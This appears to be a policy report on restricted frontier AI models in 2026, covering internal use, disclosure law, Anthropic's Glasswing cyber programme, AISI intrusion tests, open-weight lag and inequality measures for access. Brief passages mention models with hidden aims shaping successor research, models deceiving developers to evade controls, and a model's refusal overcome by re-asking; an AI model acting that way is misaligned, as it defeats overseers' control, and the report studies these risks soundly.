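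Computing power may be the tighter limit on compounding. Suppose a share *a* of the time in a research project goes on work that AI can speed up, such as programming and analysis, and the rest goes on waiting for experiments to run. If AI does its share *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − a + a/k).

With a = 0.6 and k = 10, S is about 2.2. Even if the AI's share took no time, S could not exceed 2.5, because the experiments would still take 40% of the original time. More chips would raise that limit, as would a model that chose fewer, better experiments. But a model that only writes code faster would soon approach that limit without raising it.

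Chips that run internal agents cannot serve customers at the same time. OpenAI's agents generated about 300 billion output tokens on the open problems they attempted in September, according to a company account quoted by Willison. At Astra's list price, that output would sell for $15 million.

Safety problems can slow internal work as well. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It kept certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted a major one only on August 28 (OpenAI). In August it also paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. A company therefore gains less from having a model before anyone else when it does not trust the model enough to use it freely.

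### What outsiders can find out

Most public information about internal use comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The cards vary in how precisely they date this use. Anthropic gave an exact date for Mythos Preview, but for Mythos 5 it referred only to "extensive internal use during the pre-release period". OpenAI described the controls on Astra's internal deployment but did not state when staff first got the model.

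A bigger weakness is that system cards normally appear at release, after the period of internal use is over, and a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Anthropic published a card for Mythos Preview even though it didn't put the model on general sale, but the card came out six weeks after staff began using the model.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also promises risk reports on internal models, but only when it determines that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The most capable model in its February report was Opus 4.6, although the company began using Mythos Preview internally that month.

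California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers must publish a report on a particular model only when they make that model available to others.

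SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in at another company might meet neither test.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It broadly follows California's approach by requiring developers to publish frameworks, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

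European law depends more on release. The EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a model that writes the code for ChatGPT is essential to a product, but that argument would be hard to make for a research prototype. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to assess serious risks during development as well as at release, but regulators still receive the full report on a model only around the time the model goes on sale.

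### The dispute over disclosure

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, made the fullest early case for oversight in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Charlotte Stix and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims could influence the research that produces its successors, and that a company could automate its research and gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed. They recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules for which staff and systems may use a model and for what purposes, and share key facts with selected outsiders such as governments.

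The Hugging Face break-in makes their case look stronger than it did in 2025. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said that an unreleased model involved was an internal-only research prototype "never intended for public release". A rule that applies only from release would never have covered that model. The break-in also harmed another company, so it is hard to argue that internal use concerns only the developer and its staff.

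Security is a serious objection to public disclosure. If a company announces that it has a much stronger model, foreign intelligence agencies learn what to steal, and rivals might move faster. Even a rumour can spur rivals. OpenAI said it began its September mathematics effort partly because it had heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Confidential reports to a government would avoid much of this, but the public would have to rely on officials who might want the model for themselves.

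Companies could also object that they make many versions of a model during training and cannot report every one. This seems manageable if a rule applies only when a model beats the company's best public model by some margin and staff outside the training team start to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat wider internal use as a distinct step with its own safety checks.

Disclosure would tell people that a stronger model exists without letting them use it. To give people access, Dwarkesh Patel has proposed requiring companies to release a model 90 days before using it to build another. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have used Fable 5 to build another model until September 7, six days after it released Fable 5.1.

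Patel's rule would limit compounding, and people who want slower AI development might welcome the delay. But it would also reward companies for releasing models as early as possible. Anthropic spent the months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 strengthening its safeguards, and a company eager to start the 90 days would have a reason to shorten that work. The rule would also have to specify whether a safeguarded version counts as public access, particularly one that sends AI research requests to a weaker model.

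## How long a restriction lasts and what defenders do with the time

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April partly because it had no safeguards strong enough for a public release. The company also wanted defenders to have the model before attackers could get anything similar. In August, Anthropic said Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws.

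If defenders get such a model first, they can fix their software, and attackers who later get a similar one will find fewer flaws to exploit. Part of the benefit could last, because developers can also check new code with the model before shipping it. Anthropic hoped to give defenders a "permanent advantage" in this way.

The argument depends on how long the head start lasts and whether people make and install the repairs in that time. The organisations with early access also have to be the ones whose repairs protect everyone else.

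### How quickly rivals caught up

On June 2 Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The best check on this forecast comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested successive models on the same simulated attack, called The Last Ones. The model has to take over a small company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending.

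AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished in three of ten attempts.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Availability | Test | Attempts finished |
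|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Not on general sale | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not on general sale | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public, with safeguards | Zero Energy | None |
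| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Public, with safeguards | Zero Energy | All completed attempts |

Anthropic's strongest competitor had therefore roughly matched the first version of Mythos Preview on this test before Anthropic made its forecast. The newer version was still ahead, and it was the first model to finish AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower. By August, four public closed models had finished The Last Ones, and the best succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

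The other half of the forecast was that rivals might release such models without safeguards. OpenAI did not do that with GPT-5.5 or Astra. AISI switched off the safeguards on both Astra models for its tests, so a criminal with an ordinary subscription would not get the same results. A rival's public model shortens the head start only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards.

Zero Energy, the December test, is much harder than The Last Ones. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models got in without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their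 resilience. The network still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

Defenders' head start on one generation of models can end at about the time the next generation arrives. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders who had spent those months fixing the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview could find then had to prepare for a model that could break into better-protected networks.

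### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter more for the length of the head start, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In cybersecurity, the best current estimate is that they trail closed models by four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

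AISI calculates the gap by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the open one and subtracting the release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks that each test one hacking skill. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the gap on those tasks is four months. On the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the gap is nearly seven months. AISI has more confidence in the shorter figure because it has many short tasks and only a few simulated networks.

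A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July, fits the estimate. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which puts it five months behind. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also tested whether models could turn 41 known browser flaws into working exploits. The strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

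If the pattern held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November, before the period in Anthropic's forecast began. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open models might take longer to match. Kimi K3 averaged fewer steps than Mythos Preview's 22, but it completed the whole attack once, and an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works.

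Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of one long run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got it to comply by asking again.

These estimates cover only cybersecurity, and AISI thinks that with more effort it could have got slightly better results from the open models. They are also measured from a closed model's release, so they leave out the weeks when its developer was already using it internally.

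### Distillation

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the gap further. The company never obtains the stronger model's weights, and its own model learns only what the answers contain, but the company avoids much of the expense of working out how to produce good answers.

Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill its models, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing so. The Decoder suggests that the Kimi K3 results lend the accusation some support, presumably because a model trained on Claude's public answers would learn plenty of ordinary programming but little about exploits, which Anthropic's safeguards keep out of those answers. Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 would fit that explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot put less effort into hacking skills.

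Developers have made distillation harder by forbidding it in their terms, blocking access from unsupported countries and, in Fable's case, passing suspicious requests to a weaker model. These measures can fail because a distiller's requests can look like those of any busy customer, and a determined company can spread them over many accounts. Stricter detection would also catch honest heavy users.

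Restricting the less safeguarded version probably does more to keep its hacking abilities from being copied. Anthropic can watch a few hundred vetted organisations much more closely than the general public, and anyone who distils Fable gets a weaker model's answers about exploits. The restriction delays copying, but it can't stop a rival from developing the same abilities independently, as OpenAI did.

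### What Glasswing found and fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told the company they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

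Anthropic did not report in May how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities its partners had confirmed or patched. It did give those figures for a separate project, in which it scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs itself.

| Stage of Anthropic's open-source scan, May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security researchers had checked them | 1,752 |
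| The checks showed they were real | 1,587 |
| The checks confirmed high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. Nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but over a third were either false or less serious than the model had rated them. The low number of patches in May was less worrying than it looks, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and many had only just heard about theirs.

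In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic published more details in October. Its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July and had so far rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*). The company expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. That estimate may be too high, since the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

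Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of those who answered disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The number of repairs matters most for the head-start argument, but it is unknown for most of Glasswing.

The public record suggests that open-source maintainers have fixed few of the flaws Anthropic has found. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck, tracks the ledger in which Anthropic lists its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by November 2, of which maintainers had fixed 217 (0.57%). Since early September, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and maintainers had fixed 15 more.

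The 0.57% figure exaggerates how slow maintainers have been, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown by which Anthropic had notified them of about 5,080 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, so they had fixed about 4%. At the autumn's pace, fixing the rest would take nearly 49 years. That is so slow that the ledger is probably missing repairs. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, and Anthropic had warned in May that maintainers patch some flaws without announcing it. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as the ledger shows, most of the reported flaws would still be open.

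Anthropic conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Why patching is the bottleneck

Finding a flaw is only the start. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has fixed it already and write a report. The maintainer then designs and releases a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Defenders beat the attackers to a flaw only if

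t_check + t_patch + t_install < L,

where L is what remains of the head start when they find the flaw, and each t is the time one stage takes. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If the checks take a month and users need 45 days to install the patch (both invented figures), the total is 89 days, which fits comfortably into four months.

The same few people have to deal with thousands of flaws. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the scans found nothing new. An open-weight model with similar abilities would probably be released long before then.

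Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three industry bodies that warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers with AI could find and use flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

Companies that fix their own code have done much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product, Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws without having to find a volunteer or negotiate a disclosure date. Glasswing's best results may likewise be in its partners' private code, which the public ledger doesn't cover. Garrity's figures are therefore good evidence about open-source software but weak evidence about Glasswing as a whole. However, anyone could pay to use Opus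 4.7, so the Claude Security repairs did not depend on restricted access.

Many partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which should speed up that stage. A person still needs to check the patches, since AI-written ones can introduce new flaws, as the companies 1Password and Veracode have shown.

Attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws by November. Garrity takes this to mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that attackers had easier targets. Todd quotes Aviv Nahum, who runs the security firm Above Security, as saying that attackers look for flaws they can reach and profit from, and that many real flaws are neither reachable nor profitable. About 1% of the flaws that AI systems found in the first half of 2026 were exploited, roughly the rate for all flaws, so the low number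 for Anthropic is not unusual.

### Credits and scanning tools

Anthropic has tried to help fix software flaws as well as find them. Its $35 million in credits for open-source security comes from the Defender Advantage Fund, which it launched in August. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work. Anthropic began with a small number of large pilot grants.

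At the November price of Mythos 5.2, the fund's $35 million in credits would pay for nearly 1.5 million long tasks at $24 each, but maintainers cannot use credits to cover their living expenses. If human attention is scarce, the fund will help mainly where the model can take over checking and patching, and it could make matters worse if recipients use the credits to find more flaws. Anthropic had earlier given open-source security organisations $4 million in cash, which was a much smaller sum but more flexible.

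Maintainers can also skip Anthropic's queue by using the free scans for open-source projects that it introduced in October. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service sends established projects the model's findings immediately, without human review. It is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it offers little to the most overstretched ones.

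The service also leaves maintainers to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Anthropic claimed in its ledger at the time that 94.2% of its checked findings were real. One project is weak evidence, and other researchers have already searched curl very thoroughly, but the difference suggests that Anthropic's reviewers had been saving maintainers a lot of work.

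Claude Security passes on Mythos's findings about companies' own code in much the same way. Each finding comes with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix, but the customer can't use the scan to ask Mythos for an exploit.

This is a sensible limit because, in Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 was no better than the public Opus 5 at finding flaws, but far better at turning them into exploits. Passing on findings therefore gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is still somewhat risky for open-source programs, because anyone can copy the code and a finding shows attackers where to look.

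### Who had to wait

The obvious complaint about the head start is that large companies got it while hospitals, small firms and poorer countries waited. Anthropic argues that repairs to widely used software protect people who never get Mythos. Giving the 50 places to companies whose code so many people depend on probably protected more people than giving them to 50 clinics would have.

But a clinic still has to install each patch, and it may run old equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports. It may also have weaknesses that no vendor can fix, such as a badly configured network or software written by a former employee. A model like Mythos could help the clinic look for those weaknesses.

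At first, information spread less freely than patches because Glasswing's original rules kept findings inside the programme. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that large American banks used Mythos Preview to look for flaws and passed what they learned to community and regional banks that lacked access. Anthropic later let partners share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public, subject to the usual rules on responsible disclosure. This was an easy way to spread the benefit, and it would have helped more if Anthropic had allowed it from the start.

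Regional hospitals, municipal utilities and smaller security firms became eligible to apply for Mythos on October 6, 182 days after the Glasswing launch. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a hospital that applied that day might have had a month or no time at all before open-weight models matched Mythos. The June expansion had included some healthcare organisations, but Anthropic chose them itself.

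It is harder to judge how poorer countries fared, because Anthropic declined to name the members it added in June, though it said it intended to reach many more countries. In the meantime, organisations in poorer countries could use open-weight models, which cost little to run and require no one's approval. A ministry that was never on the list may get its first useful help from the same release that ends a large bank's head start.

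### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI argued for wider access because every security team needs good tools. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at the company, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. Anthropic argued that no company yet had safeguards that could stop criminals from misusing such a model, so a general release would help attackers as much as defenders.

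Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, which would make Anthropic's model less exceptional than its launch suggested. The warning also brought Anthropic enormous attention, and the company released few details that outsiders could check. But AISI, a government body with no commercial interest in the models, found that both were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, which supports the warning.

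OpenAI's later decisions make Altman's criticism harder to defend. In September it limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Matin again explained the policy, arguing that without the right safeguards those abilities "could also make attackers more effective" (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems.

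OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking features but sold the rest of the model, whereas Anthropic at first kept all of Mythos Preview from the public. In April, a novelist or an accountant couldn't use Mythos Preview for anything. The difference between the two companies' approaches mostly disappeared in June, when Anthropic began selling Fable 5.

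## Ways to measure how capability is distributed

In April 2026, hundreds of millions of people were using some AI model, and about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Access could count as very broad or very narrow, depending on what one measures. Economists have the same difficulty measuring how income is distributed. Most of their formulas also work for AI capability, though some give misleading results.

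### What to decide before measuring

The *Handbook on Inequality Measurement for Country Studies* (Shifa and Ranchhod, 2026) tells researchers to settle three questions first: inequality of what, among whom, and over what period. The period matters more for AI than for income because models change quickly. For example, any figure for Fable 5 in June 2026 would depend on the week it covered.

Measuring how capability is distributed requires choosing a unit, usually people, firms or countries. Suppose a country has one bank with 10,000 employees and 1,000 firms with ten employees each, and only the bank has the restricted version of a model. Then 0.1% of firms have it, half of all employees work somewhere that has it, and the country counts as having it. If the bank lets only its 25 security testers use the model, about 0.1% of employees have access.

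Income researchers have the same problem with household surveys. Shifa and Ranchhod explain that most surveys record income for a whole household, and researchers often divide it equally among the members, which hides any inequality inside the home. Dividing a company's AI use equally among its staff would likewise hide the difference between the 25 testers and everyone else.

"Of what" could mean four quantities.

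- Eligibility is the easiest to establish, because developers publish their rules. It is also the most flattering, since anyone in a supported country with a credit card is eligible for Fable.
- Use shows who has actually started, but some people don't use AI because they don't want to.
- Spending shows how much people commit to AI, but it falls when prices fall. Someone who now pays $20 for what used to cost $100 has lost nothing.
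- Effective capability, meaning what a person can get done after fallbacks and limits, comes closest to what matters. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires fallback rates for individual users.

The usual measure of effective capability is a benchmark score. Other measures are the length of task a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work, and the cost per task, which determines how many tasks a user's budget covers. At the prices given earlier, $120 a month buys five long tasks on Fable 5.2 or 20 on GPT-6 Sol. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines ability and cost by estimating one capability number for each model and using it to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services.

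### An invented population

The following population of 1,000 people is invented. Each score is a person's effective capability on a test marked out of 100.

| Group | People | Score | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Free models | 500 | 55 | 27,500 |
| Paid models | 190 | 80 | 15,200 |
| Vetted users | 8 | 85 | 680 |
| Laboratory staff | 2 | 90 | 180 |

The total is 43,560, so the mean score is 43.6.

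The simplest measure is the share n/N, where n people out of N have access to a given tier. Here 70% have some model, 20% have at least the best public version, and 1% have something better. The share is hard to misunderstand as long as the tier is specified, but it doesn't show how far apart the tiers are or how much anyone uses them.

An access lag in days is

L = t_B − t_A

Here t_A is the date when the first group reached a given level of ability, and t_B is the date when the second group reached it. Comparing levels of ability is better than comparing model names, because a cheaper model with a different name may overtake the one people are waiting for.

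Leaving out groups that are still waiting for access makes the lag look shorter. Suppose six out of ten groups got access after 14, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 days, and the other four still have none after 120. The average for the six is 42 days, but the median for all ten is 75. A lag also doesn't show how much people lost by waiting.

The gap between the top and the median user is either the difference, y_top − y_median, or the ratio, y_top / y_median. In this example, the top user scores 90 and the median user, who has a free model, scores 55, so the difference is 35 points and the ratio is about 1.6. Both depend on who counts as the top user. The person at the 95th percentile has a paid model and scores 80, so comparing that person with the median user would leave out the restricted tier.

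The share held by the top 1% is

S = (total for the top 1% of people) / (total for everyone).

The top ten people hold 860 of the 43,560 points, or 2.0%. This measure is usually more informative for use or spending than for scores, because nobody can score above 100. It also doesn't measure differences among the other 99%.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is the most common measure of income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. Its formula compares every person with every other:

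G = Σ_i Σ_j |y_i − y_j| / (2N²μ)

Here y_i and y_j are two people's scores, N is the number of people and μ is the mean. In the invented population, two people chosen at random differ by 31.2 points on average. Dividing that by twice the mean gives a Gini of 0.358.

If the ten people at the top lose their special access and drop to 80, the score of the best public version, the restricted tier disappears but the Gini falls only to 0.357. If instead the ten keep their access and the 300 people with nothing get a free model, the Gini falls to 0.068.

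| Measure | Original population | Top ten cut to 80 | Free models for the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with some access | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Share with more than the best public version | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Top score minus median | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| Share of points held by the top 1% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Gini | 0.358 | 0.357 | 0.068 |
| Theil index | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.013 |

About 84% of the differences summed in the Gini coefficient come from pairs in which one person has no access, and only 2.7% come from pairs that include one of the top ten. The Gini is therefore a reasonable measure of exclusion from AI but almost useless for judging a restricted tier. Anyone who reports it should also give the gap and the lag at the top.

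The standard deviation has the same weakness. It falls from 30.1 to 30.0 when the top ten lose their advantage.

### The Theil index

The Theil index is useful for finding out where inequality comes from. Its formula is

T = (1/N) Σ_i (y_i/μ) ln(y_i/μ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and its maximum is ln N, or about 6.9 for 1,000 people. The invented population has a Theil index of 0.373. The number means little by itself, but it splits exactly into a part within groups and a part between them:

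T = Σ_g s_g T_g + Σ_g s_g ln(μ_g/μ)

Here s_g is group g's share of the total score, T_g is the index within the group and μ_g is the group's mean. *Inequality measures and their decompositions*, a World Bank technical note, gives the decomposition for the whole family of indices that includes Theil's.

Suppose the 1,000 people live in two countries. North has 400 people: all ten at the top, 160 others with paid models, 210 with free ones and 20 with nothing. South has 600 people: 30 with paid models, 290 with free ones and 280 with nothing. The mean score is 63.0 in North and 30.6 in South, but the difference between the countries accounts for only 0.065 of the total, or 17%. The other 83% is within the countries, mostly in South, where nearly half the people have nothing and the rest have the same paid or free models as people in North.

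A score of zero should add nothing to the sum, because y ln y approaches zero as y does. But a computer can't take the logarithm of zero, and Shifa and Ranchhod warn that people with zero income automatically drop out of the calculation. Dropping the 300 people who have no access lowers the index from 0.373 to 0.016, so an analyst who didn't notice the omission could report that capability was almost equally distributed.

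### The usage index

To compare countries, Anthropic (2025) introduced an index that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population:

I_c = u_c / p_c

On Anthropic's index, a country scores above 1 if it uses Claude more than its working-age population would suggest. The index can also be calculated for regions. Anthropic (2026) found that the top five US states had 50% of the country's use and 38% of its working-age people, for a combined index of 1.3.

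The same calculation with capability instead of use gives 1.45 for North and 0.70 for South. These indices also appear in the Theil formula because each is the group's mean divided by the overall mean. A researcher who has each country's share of use (u_c) and its index (I_c) can calculate the between-country part by summing u_c ln(I_c) over all countries.

The index measures only relative use, so it stays the same if everyone in the world doubles their use. One country's index can fall because another country has started using Claude more. The index also treats each country as one unit, so it doesn't show that 280 people in South have nothing.

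None of these measures shows whether access follows wealth. The Gini would be 0.358 whether the 300 people without access were all poor or a random mixture of rich and poor. Health researchers use a concentration index to measure this. *Nonuniform and inequitable healthcare accessibility losses during flooding-amplified congestion across US cities* (2026) reports both a Gini for access to hospitals and a concentration index, which ranks neighbourhoods by social vulnerability instead of by access.

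The World Bank note gives a form of the Gini that makes the connection clear:

G = 2 cov(y, F) / μ

Here F is a person's rank by score, from 0 to 1, and cov is the covariance, which measures how much score and rank vary together. Replacing F with the person's rank by income turns the formula into a concentration index. For the 1,000 people, the index would be 0.358 if the ranking by income matched the ranking by score exactly, and about zero if income and score were unrelated.

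### How the yardstick changes the answer

The Gini barely reflects the top of the invented population, partly because the test has a maximum score of 100. The next table measures the same people in two other ways, again with invented figures. Each row lists values for the five groups in order, from no access to laboratory staff.

| Yardstick | Top person compared with median | Share held by top 1% | Gini | Gini if the top ten had only the best public version |
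|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score: 0, 55, 80, 85, 90 | 1.6 times | 2.0% | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Longest task in hours: 0, 1, 8, 16, 40 | 40 times | 9.3% | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| Computing used, in units: 0, 1, 10, 100, 2,000 | 2,000 times | 66.7% | 0.880 | 0.660 |

With computing as the yardstick, the Gini reacts strongly when the top ten lose their advantage. Alvaredo (2010), in *A Note on the Relationship between Top Income Shares and the Gini*, explains why. The Gini is generally more sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution than at its ends, but a tiny group can still move it if the group holds a large enough share. For a top group with population share P and share S of the total,

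G = G_top·P·S + G_rest·(1 − P)(1 − S) + S − P,

where G_top and G_rest are the Ginis inside the two groups. The last part, S − P, is what the top group adds by being ahead of everyone else. It comes to 0.01 for scores and 0.66 for computing.

The formula also shows how much inequality a survey can miss. In the United States, the Gini rose by 6.2 points between 1976 and 2006 according to survey data, after an adjustment for a change in method. When Alvaredo added the top 1%'s share from tax records, including capital gains, the rise was 11.7 points. Usage figures that leave out a developer's own staff probably understate inequality in the same way. If two people in a laboratory use more computing than everyone else combined, as in the table's last row, data on customers alone would miss most of the inequality.

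### Scores without a natural zero

Unlike incomes, test scores have no true zero, so a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20. If the test's designers added 50 points to every score, the five groups would get 50, 105, 130, 135 and 140, and the Gini would drop from 0.358 to 0.167 even though nobody's ability had changed. For this reason, *The Gini Coefficient’s Magic Does Not Work on Standardized Test Scores* calls the measure "meaningless" for such scores, whose mean and spread the test's developers choose.

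Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that standard statistical tools require variables with known scale properties, and that researchers seldom check whether AI measurements have them.

The zero in the invented population is also questionable, since a person without AI can still do some of the work. If the 300 people would score 20 on their own, the Gini is 0.230. That may better measure what people can get done, while 0.358 better measures what they get from AI. A difference in points, such as the 35 between the top and the median, doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

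Points may not be of equal size either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat near 0%, where the test is too hard, and near 100%, where it is too easy. A common curve of this kind is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. On this curve, going from 85% to 90% takes 2.3 times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 55%. The five points between vetted users and laboratory staff could therefore represent a larger difference than the same number of points in the middle of the scale.

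Such scales make it easier to compare models tested on different benchmarks, but they also make the lack of a true zero more obvious. The scale in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) sets OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 to zero, so any weaker model has a negative score. A Gini coefficient calculated from such scores is meaningless, and a person with no model has no obvious place on the scale.

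The indexes used to measure capability can also change over time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that Artificial Analysis has published three named versions of its composite index since 2024 and recalculated it at least five more times without changing the name. Depending on the recalculation, a model's new score was typically 0.56 to 0.88 times its old one, so a user who kept the same model could appear to have lost almost half of its capability.

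### Small gaps in cybersecurity

A gap of five points can matter a lot in cybersecurity. An attack on a company network may take 32 steps, as in the AI Security Institute's simulation. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't retry, it completes the attack with probability 0.90³², or 3.4%. At 95% per step, the probability is 19.4%, nearly six times as high.

Real attackers can retry, and the steps aren't independent, so the exact numbers don't matter. But Anthropic's own tests showed a similar pattern. Mythos 5.1 matched Opus 5 at finding flaws and was far better at exploiting them.

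For dangerous abilities, it is better to set a threshold and count the people above it:

H = (number of people with y ≥ z) / N

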